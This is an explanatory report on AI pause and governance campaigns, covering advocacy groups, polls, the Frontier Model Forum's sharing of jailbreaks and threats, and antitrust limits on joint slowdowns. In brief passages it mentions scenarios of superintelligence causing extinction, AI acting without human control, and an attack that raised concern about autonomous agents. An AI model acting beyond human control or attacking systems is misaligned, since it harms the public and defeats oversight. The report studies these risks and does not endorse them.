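| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | An agreement, led by the US and China, that restricts large training runs and dangerous research | Research papers and a popular book | Several million dollars a year |
| AI Futures Project | A verified US–China deal that delays superintelligence to 2040 | Detailed scenarios | A small research team |

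MIRI was studying how to control advanced AI long before today's frontier developers existed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on its technical governance team drafted an agreement that would halt dangerous advances while leaving today's safe applications in use. Verification is central to their draft because they assume the parties won't trust each other.

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence leads to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 it published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the group thinks should happen. In this scenario, the US and Chinese governments strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and researchers spend the extra decade making AI safe and spreading its power widely. Even with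 this delay, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the group's view as accepting that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, calls a joint regulatory regime the linchpin of the plan. He suggests comparing politicians' proposals with the plan, such as a data centre ban or weaker rules to beat China, by asking where each would lead and whether that is any better. The question is fair, but it also applies to Plan A, which starts from a deal that neither government has offered and that nobody can yet verify.

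### Three open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. According to Longterm Wiki, the letter drew more than 30,000 signatures but led to no policy action. No leading lab announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his AI company xAI that July. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an early draft of the letter, so his statement is poor evidence that the letter delayed anything.

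Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis, Amodei and Altman signed it, according to the Free Beacon. The statement didn't call for any action, so they could sign without changing their plans. It later proved useful to campaigners, who could quote the industry's own leaders to sceptical politicians.

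The institute's October 2025 statement went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but not the heads of the leading American developers. Legislators in London and Washington have since put similar bans into bills, though ControlAI, not the Future of Life Institute, drafted the British one.

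The letters show a trade-off between strong demands and support from company leaders. The heads of the leading companies signed the letter that required nothing but, apart from Musk in 2023, did not sign the two that would have constrained them.

### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI began writing to British parliamentarians in December 2024 without any contacts among them. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, by founder Andrea Miotti (2026), describes a simple method of meeting every relevant person, explaining the danger of extinction "without mincing words", asking for public support, and repeating. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026). About three staff held more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the politicians they briefed who were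 not already supporters signed afterwards.

Emails from the public were far less effective than meetings. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which brought in an estimated 5 to 10 supporters. That is at least 1,000 emails for each signature, compared with roughly two meetings.

The 93 parliamentarians at Westminster make up about 6% of the two houses, and almost half of them sit in the unelected Lords. The analysis by lgonza and a co-author ranks ControlAI at or near the top of nine British campaigns for speed of recruitment, but the ranking depends on what is counted. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, while ControlAI signed up about 46 in 16. But the People's Pledge had wealthy, well-connected organisers and a cause that most voters already supported. Both co-authors disclose that they belong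 to a volunteer community that works with ControlAI and that they let ControlAI comment on their draft.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", but asks only for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which the government had already promised. Supporters who signed it were therefore not endorsing the ban that ControlAI itself wants.

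What the supporters did next is better evidence of commitment:

- Peers held two debates in the House of Lords on superintelligence and the risk of extinction. By July 2026 Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, was leading ControlAI's push there, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*
- In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it.
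- Shortly before Senator Sanders introduced his bill in Washington, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would make developing superintelligence a crime, restrict the steps that lead to it, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

Fewer MPs sign on as the commitment grows, with about 46 backing a statement and 11 backing an amendment. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that these very rarely become law because the government controls most of Parliament's time. ControlAI is weakest at influencing the government. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI, by lgonza's count. Burnham's four guardrails for the Manchester Compact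 don't include a ban on superintelligence.

PauseAI works more in public, but its protests have been small. In June 2025, about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking the promises it made in Seoul by releasing a model without a proper safety report. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a PauseAI letter making the same complaint, which suggests that a small group with a specific, checkable accusation can win more political support than its size implies.

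### How the answer changes with the question

Between 21% and 68% of Americans want to stop the development of more powerful AI, depending on the question. The table draws on six questions from Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

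| Choice on offer | Sample | Wants a stop | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose a bill that pauses advanced AI until a regulator exists and bans superintelligence for good | More than 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | 68% | 25% oppose |
| Support or oppose a temporary pause until regulations are stronger | 1,509 adults, July–August 2025 | 67% | 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
| Ban more powerful AI until research proves it safe, or have no regulation | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | 63% | 17% no regulation, 20% not sure |
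| Pause to reduce the risks, or continue for the benefits | 2,064 adults, September 2026 | 48% | 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Stop, slow down, keep the same pace, or speed up | Adults, September 2026 | 30% | 47% slow down, 14% same pace, 5% speed up |
| Ban more powerful AI until research proves it safe, or require safety standards | The same 1,007 likely voters | 21% | 66% standards, 13% not sure |

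The last two Quinnipiac figures come from Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Support is highest when pollsters describe a single proposal and ask for a yes or no, and it falls when they offer a middle option. Most of these polls differ in date and sample as well as wording, but the AI Policy Institute tested the same ban against two alternatives in one two-day survey. Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was safety standards than when it was no regulation. Most supporters of a ban therefore seem to care more about having AI regulated than about the ban itself.

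Who pays for a poll matters too. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found in 2025 that 64% of adults wanted an "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe, which is roughly what the institute campaigns for. The same survey found that 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development, so the two answers overlap and a campaigner can quote either. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, reported that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that most wanted to slow it down.

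Polls on extinction vary just as much. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, in the Politico poll that Blaze Media reported, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but only 17% thought it almost certain. In October, 33% saw a high risk of extinction in an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). When YouGov asked about "a technology" without mentioning AI, 41% were concerned that it would end the human race (*Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*). Some of the worry about AI in these polls may therefore be a more general unease.

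The polls give conflicting results on which generation is more worried. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rises with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. But in the Ipsos poll, people under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society. An Associated Press poll with the research centre NORC also found more alarm about the pace of AI among under-30s than over-60s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The age results from Ipsos and AP-NORC are probably more accurate, because their panels were recruited at random, while the institute used volunteers from online panels.

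In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% said AI is developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Opinion is similar abroad. A Politico poll in six countries that month found support for a pause ranging from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to the Ukrainian site Irtafax.

### Trends, priorities and votes

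The longest trend comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes them more excited or more concerned. The share answering "more concerned" was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, including in June 2026.

Nearly all of the change came in eight months that included ChatGPT's first wave of popularity, the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement. Pew's data can't separate their effects, but ChatGPT seems a likelier cause than a letter because millions of people were trying it for themselves. Pew's figure has not changed in three further years of campaigning. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose later, by 11 points in a year to 55% in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's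 *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). It was 53% in September, after the Hugging Face attack and the staff letter.

Most of this worry has little weight when people vote. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Only about 2% did both, so more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two issues. They may doubt that politicians can help. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI, a larger share than trusted either one.

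Jain's poll ended in early June, before the summer's incidents, and AI probably mattered more to voters by the midterms. In late October, more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), but voters can oppose this without choosing a candidate because of it.

The White House accord fell well short of what the public wanted, as it provides for neither a slowdown nor independent safety standards. In the Quinnipiac poll, published the day after the signing, 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these delayed progress.

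Politicians may also listen to developers more than to campaigners. When Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed a more cautious approach in September, she said it was because the people building the technology had expressed clear concerns, the Greek site Dnews reported. Anthropic made the clearest change of conduct in 2026 by delaying its next training run, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still rejects a pause. Campaigns could still have influenced the delay, since Amodei has to recruit from and sell to a worried public, but no dated record connects them to it.

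### Which messages persuade

Polls can't show what persuades people, because those who have heard a message may differ in other ways from those who haven't. An experiment assigns people to messages at random, so any later difference between the groups comes from the message or chance.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three persuasion experiments in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which they still considered much more pressing. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from bias and lost jobs, at least for ordinary readers. The experiments measured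 opinions straight after participants read a few headlines, so they don't show whether anyone later wrote to a politician or voted differently.

Experiments must be large to detect small persuasive effects. If two groups of 1,000 people read different leaflets and about half of each group then supports a pause, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 4.4 percentage points. An experiment of that size could not reliably detect a leaflet that persuades 2 people in 100. Measuring the difference to within 2 points takes about 4,800 people in each group, which most campaign groups could not afford for every leaflet.

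The AI Policy Institute's survey asked voters about a ban on local data centres, using identical wording for the ban but two different alternatives. Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI rules and 38% when it was data centres with safety requirements and protections for workers. For a group that wants a ban, whether voters have a credible compromise available may matter more than the wording of its leaflets.

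ControlAI's conversion rate of nearly one in two does not show how many politicians its briefings persuaded, because there was no control group. Politicians who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who refuse, and some might have signed after an email. Since ControlAI plans to contact every legislator anyway, it could test the effect with little extra work by choosing at random which half to approach first. After a few months, it could compare the two halves' speeches, questions and signatures. This would show whether briefings change what legislators do as well as what they sign.

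### A ban or gradual steps

ControlAI objects to company plans even when they go further than the law. Amodei's June proposal would let the government block the release of dangerous models, but ControlAI's staff argued that the danger begins earlier, with development. They also argued that relying on a coalition of democracies to take the lead would leave everyone cutting corners to win, and that a country losing the race would still have a reason to attack before the winner gained a decisive advantage.

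Amodei's November principles partly address the first objection, because they let the authorities stop training and internal use. They don't address the other two, since he still wants democracies to stay ahead. ControlAI's criticism that the June essay barely mentioned loss of control was too harsh, since the essay's proposed tests covered it.

Senator Sanders's position is similar to ControlAI's. When Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call to pace the frontier, Sanders called it "a start, but it's not enough", and said that people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, NDTV (2026) reported. Supporters of gradual steps reply that no system for stopping AI development exists yet. Auditors, incident reports and inspectors inside companies are useful under weak rules and essential under a ban, so building them helps both sides. The risk for supporters of a ban is that governments adopt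 these measures and go no further.

In polls, voters prefer standards to a ban by three to one, which favours gradual steps wherever a legislature has a serious bill on standards. They also prefer a ban to no regulation by more than three to one, so a campaign for a ban may do well where no other regulation is proposed. Ban campaigns might also help moderates by making standards look like a compromise, though nobody has tested this.

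Supporters of a halt also disagree about how long it should last. Kokotajlo wants a temporary one and told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". A longer halt would have to survive changes of government in two rival states, and if the agreement collapsed, the race would resume with whatever chips had accumulated in the meantime. Some readers of Plan A proposed that both countries destroy a large share of their existing chips as part of the deal, which would make a collapse less dangerous but would also make the deal much harder to sign.

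### Exaggeration and rivals

Critics of the campaigns, including accelerationists who want AI to develop as fast as possible, accuse them of treating extinction as inevitable. Most researchers who worry about extinction make a more limited claim. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said in September that the risk from present models is low, but put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Some campaign material is less careful. ControlAI's statement to parliamentarians says that superintelligence, which nobody has built, "would" compromise security, rather than "could". A campaigner can defend the stronger wording as a judgment about an extreme technology, but a legislator who signed the statement because of expert opinion has endorsed a more certain claim than many of the experts would make.

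Campaigns may also emphasise the wrong danger for their audience. In the Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% saw a high risk to jobs, while about half as many saw a high risk of extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. The Hugging Face attack made the worry about AI agents more concrete than any leaflet had.

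One objection to a pause is that a country that pauses hands the lead to rivals that don't. Free Beacon calls this unilateral disarmament in criticising a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would outlaw building additional AI computing power in the United States. The objection has force against that bill and against Sobel's, which would bind Google DeepMind in London but would not bind its parent company in California until other countries agreed to a ban. It is much weaker against the proposals from MIRI and the AI Futures Project, which take effect only if China joins. The difficulty with those proposals is getting China to agree and checking that it complies.

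Some opponents of racing also question how the idea of a race with China spread. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it partly to technology leaders such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and to research centres that Open Philanthropy funded. That funding is awkward for the safety movement, because Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the movement's work. But who spread the idea does not affect whether Chinese companies would overtake American ones during a pause.

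Americans also have mixed views on AI competition and safety. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important for the US to keep competing with China, yet 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead, according to Elbalad News. In the Politico poll, nearly half of Trump's voters thought the US should not fall behind other countries in AI even if keeping its lead meant taking risks, while 44% of them supported a pause.

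## What the organisations and their funders report about their own results

Most groups that try to slow or govern the AI race publish accounts of their own work, partly to persuade donors to renew their support. These accounts are often the best source on money, staff and dates, but they are weaker on cause and effect because the groups choose which results to mention. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, is a good test case because outsiders can check several of its claims against other records.

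### Who belongs to the Forum and who pays for it

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It still had the same six members in June 2026. The Forum's *Membership* page says a company must be able to build or run frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge their risks, publish guidelines for managing those risks and support outside research. It must also have safety reviews that could delay a model's release, and promise at least three years of financial support. These conditions favour companies that already document their safety work, which is consistent with members' high scores in the White House audit.

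Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, according to its *Our mission*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or an average of $500,000 per member in the second year. Each member has one seat on the board. All six directors are company executives, mostly from policy or public affairs, so the Forum is unlikely to criticise a member in public.

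*Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) described the Forum as perhaps "the first true A.I. lobby" when its founders announced it. The Forum's tax status as an American trade association would allow it to lobby, but its policy is not to. Its director, Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that he would not argue for specific measures. He then recommended strengthening existing channels between companies and government instead of creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on what competition law lets companies share. These are policy preferences, but American lobbying law doesn't count testimony to Congress as lobbying, so the Forum can advise legislators this way without breaking its policy. Its members lobby in their own names.

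### What the members share

In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about three kinds of danger, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page defines:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt its training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who might be behind them and how they work.
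- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

The Frontier Model Forum runs a confidential channel for these warnings. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of the shared information, including better safeguards, new tests and plans for incidents. For example, if Google found a prompt that got its model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it could send the prompt to Anthropic. Anthropic could then test Claude against it and fix any weakness, but could not use the information to make Claude more capable.

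Companies lose little by sharing jailbreaks, since blocking one doesn't help a rival develop AI faster. Sharing information about dangerous capabilities is riskier. A company that warns others that its new model can find unknown software flaws also reveals how strong the model is, and in some models of AI races that information leads close rivals to cut corners on safety. The agreement limits how companies use the warning, but their executives will still know what it revealed.

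The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and safety protocols. They had also used these exchanges to develop guidance on requests that could serve either research or an attack. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-member frontier companies. In May it said the exchanges had produced "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

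Neither document includes the number of warnings the members exchanged or an example of a flaw that a member fixed. OpenAI did give such details about the flaws CAISI found. The Forum could publish the number of warnings, and how many led to a fix, without helping an attacker.

The May document also argues that near misses and less serious incidents belong in voluntary channels, because broad reporting laws would overwhelm regulators with weak signals and companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report. Both points are reasonable for false alarms but less convincing for an event like the attack on Hugging Face two months later, which fell below California's reporting threshold. If companies handled such events only through the Forum's channel, six competitors might know about an attack while the government and the public did not.

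### The effort against model copying

The best-documented use of the channel protects the members' business as well as the public. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a new model on a stronger model's answers, which is much cheaper than building an equally capable model from scratch. It is adversarial when a developer does it on a large scale against the stronger model's terms of service.

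Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. OpenAI's confirmation is better evidence that members use the channel than anything in the Forum's own updates.

The companies have a safety reason for this work, because a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. They also have a commercial reason. A source told Bloomberg that US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars in profit a year. The three companies had not shown how much of China's progress depends on copying. The case shows that rivals can cooperate quickly against a shared competitor, but not that they would cooperate on a measure that cost them sales.

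### Which of the Forum's claims outsiders can check

| Claim | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| It publishes guidance on managing frontier risks | 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026 |
| It played "a key role in pioneering" safety frameworks | Its first brief on the parts of a framework came out in November 2024, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs |
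| It allocated more than $10 million with the AI Safety Fund | Two rounds of grants, worth $4 million and just over $5.2 million |
| The fund paid for new safety tests | One finished test of 322 questions on virus research, and another of about 1,000 prompts awaiting publication |
| Shared information has made members' models safer | No figures or examples |

The dates on the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page weaken the claim about pioneering frameworks, although the Forum may have helped companies that wrote theirs later. The Forum published a brief on risk thresholds on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline companies had accepted in Seoul, and Meta published its first framework that month.

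The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 as a $12 million project, paid for by the Forum's four founders, Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The first round went to 12 recipients and the second, in November 2025, to 11. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, so the claim of more than $10 million must include something else, possibly the direct grants outside the fund that the annual report mentions.

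The virology test is the fund's clearest result. SecureBio built it to measure how well a model can solve practical problems in a virus laboratory, and company safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. The Forum can fairly claim to have helped pay for a test that people use, though SecureBio might have found the money elsewhere.

### What competition law lets rivals agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat a few kinds, including deals to limit output, as illegal whatever the reason. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause the same way, because the companies would be agreeing not to make or release products.

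Safety may not be a defence in an antitrust case. An American engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous construction, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since its worst risks fall on people who never bought the product, but few company lawyers would want their company to be the first to test this in court.

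He compares several versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and others pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself and high if they sign a formal agreement. A middle version, in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor, is easier to defend. Duties to notify rivals, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove an illegal agreement. A law requiring companies to stop would remove most of the problem, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy.

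Sharing warnings carries much less antitrust risk than sharing release dates or the speed of development. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to break competition law. Information about jailbreaks and attack methods is similar. Even so, uncertainty about the rules limited what companies shared about model copying, according to Bloomberg's sources.

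Officials have offered some reassurance but no exemption. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, two leading enforcers from the Biden administration, also thought existing law was enough. The Justice Department and the FTC had already opened an inquiry into new guidance for competitors that collaborate, and extended its comment period to May 2026 (Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026)). In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown needs special protection.

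Guidance would not stop private lawsuits. On 18 September four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down when their leaders endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September, and also cite the July staff letter, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The endorsements look like weak evidence of a deal, since Altman adopted only part of the plan and Musk promised nothing. But a company can spend years defending such a case, and if it loses, it pays three times the damage.

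The Forum's members can therefore warn each other about dangers fairly safely, but they would take a serious legal risk by agreeing on how fast to develop AI. The regular meetings that companies promised in the White House accord carry the same risk.

### A second industry body

Three of the Forum's founders want a body with a stronger role. OpenAI said in September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies hoped to start it by early 2027, without government oversight (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

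Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the authority, whose name is provisional, would set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports and would certify outside auditors. Its founders took the idea from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA can fine or expel firms, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Nobody has explained how the new authority would punish a member. Without a regulator behind it, it would have the same weakness as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

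### How other groups describe their impact

| Organisation | What it counts | What would be better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Jobs that people took after its training programmes | The careers of similar applicants it turned down |
| Institute for Law & AI | Staff, applications, events and advisory roles | Clauses that changed after its advice |
| ControlAI | Politicians briefed, supporters, debates and hearings | What similar politicians did without a briefing |

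GovAI, the research organisation that surveyed experts in 2023, reports that people from its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute (GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*). People in these jobs can put policies into practice. But the programmes choose promising applicants, some of whom would have got similar jobs anyway. GovAI could estimate its contribution by comparing the careers of people it only just accepted with those of people it only just rejected.

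The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) does legal research and advises governments. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it grew from 20 to 28 staff that year and received 9.5 times as many applications for one of its fellowships as in the year before. These figures show that people want to work there. Its legal advice to the European AI Office on the Code of Practice is closer to a policy outcome, but how much advisers influence a text varies widely.

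ControlAI makes the boldest causal claims. In its *2025 Impact report*, the campaign group says it "sparked" two debates in the House of Lords and that its work "led to" a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Parliamentary records could test this by showing who asked for each debate or hearing, and ControlAI could say when it first met them. Its claims would be more plausible if the politicians had never raised the subject before ControlAI briefed them than if they had raised it for years.

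### How two groups can claim the same law

LawAI's director advised on the European Code of Practice, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of one of the expert groups that drafted it. Both organisations can truthfully list the code among their achievements, but the EU's AI Act already called for such a code, so neither is the reason it exists. Each can take credit only for what it contributed beyond what a replacement would have.

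Double counting is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a drafting group and a campaign group work on the same bill:

| Who works on the bill | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|
| Neither group | 10% |
| The drafting group only | 40% |
| The campaign group only | 30% |
| Both groups | 80% |

The drafting group can say the chance would have been 30% without it, so it added 50 percentage points. The campaign group can say the chance would have been 40% without it, so it added 40. Both are right, and together they claim 90 points, although the chance rose by only 70, from 10% to 80%. A donor who gave the two groups $3 million and added up their claims would think each point cost about $33,000, when it actually cost about $43,000.

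The Shapley value, a method from economics, splits the credit by averaging what each group adds over every order in which the groups could have joined. The drafting group adds 30 points if it joins first and 50 if it joins second, so its share is 40. The campaign group adds 20 if it joins first and 40 if it joins second, so its share is 30. The shares add up to the full 70 points.

Separate estimates can also understate what groups achieve together. If either group alone would give the bill a 70% chance and both together 75%, each adds only 5 points when the other is already working. A donor who judged them one at a time might stop funding both, and the chance would fall from 75% to 10%.

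Donors also have to ask whether someone else would have funded the same work. If there was a 60% chance that another donor would have funded the drafting group, the donor's expected contribution is 40% of that group's 40 points, or 16. The true figure also depends on what the other donor's money bought when it was spent elsewhere.

Nobody can observe these percentages directly. A donor can record a forecast before each grant and check over many grants whether its forecasts were too optimistic. It can also compare drafts of a bill from before and after a group got involved, or ask legislators what influenced them, although politicians have reason to give polite answers about people who may help them again.

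A 2017 grant shows how difficult it can be to measure what funding achieved. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its then leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI already had much larger pledges, and Open Philanthropy expected its influence to matter more than its money. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, later joined the board too and was among the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. Estimating the grant's effect would require knowing how OpenAI would have developed with other directors, which no record of events can settle.

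### Money and staff

Coefficient Giving is the field's largest donor, and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund is another important one. When a few donors pay for so much of the work, an organisation can close if one of them refuses to fund it, and groups have reason to describe their results in ways those donors prefer.

These sums are small by industry standards. A company reportedly offered a single AI researcher about $200 million, 20 times CAISI's yearly budget, as LawAI (2026) points out. The whole AI Safety Fund equals about 6% of that offer. Funding for elections and for testing models has grown much faster. Public First spent more than 20 times the Forum's 2025 revenue on the midterms, and METR raised even more than Public First spent in six months.

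In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe estimated that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and he argued that the ratio should be reversed. He directed the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for safety laws and was short of money at the time, so he had an interest in the answer. The ratio also depends on how one counts people who do both, such as a lawyer who writes papers and advises officials. It has probably changed since his estimate, which came before the large election spending of 2026. Still, the estimate is consistent with the slow progress on outside audits after experts endorsed them in 2023.

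### Closures, changes of course and the bias in survivors' reports

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025. Green-Lowe had warned that it would have to shut down because its usual donors had declined to renew their support, though he thought its work in Congress was going well. The Meridian Institute, the non-profit that first ran the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum took over the fund. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which published the 2013 race model, closed in April 2024 after years of friction with the university. GovAI, which began inside the institute, had already become independent.

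The Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved its main effort from technical research to public communication and policy because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time. This account is unusually credible because an organisation gains little by announcing that its main programme will probably fail. GovAI planned a larger presence in Washington for 2026 and training for careers outside research and policy.

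Organisations that have shut down rarely publish annual reports, so the available reports come mostly from groups that succeeded or at least kept their donors. Suppose 20 groups each try to get a law passed, and each has a one in five chance, mostly for reasons outside its control. On average, four will succeed. If donors keep funding only those four, every report the following year will describe a victory, and a reader might conclude that the groups' methods always work, even though the other 16 may have used the same methods.

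The bias is worse if donors deliberately make risky grants. Open Philanthropy has described its approach as "hits-based giving", accepting many failures in return for a few great successes. This can be a sensible way to spend money, but readers can't tell from the successes alone how often it works.

Closures can also make an approach look less effective than it is. The Center for AI Policy's failure to raise money is evidence of what its donors thought of it, but only weak evidence about whether lobbying Congress works. Donors could correct part of the bias with little effort by publishing the aim of every grant when they make it and a short note later on whether the group achieved it, including for groups that have closed.
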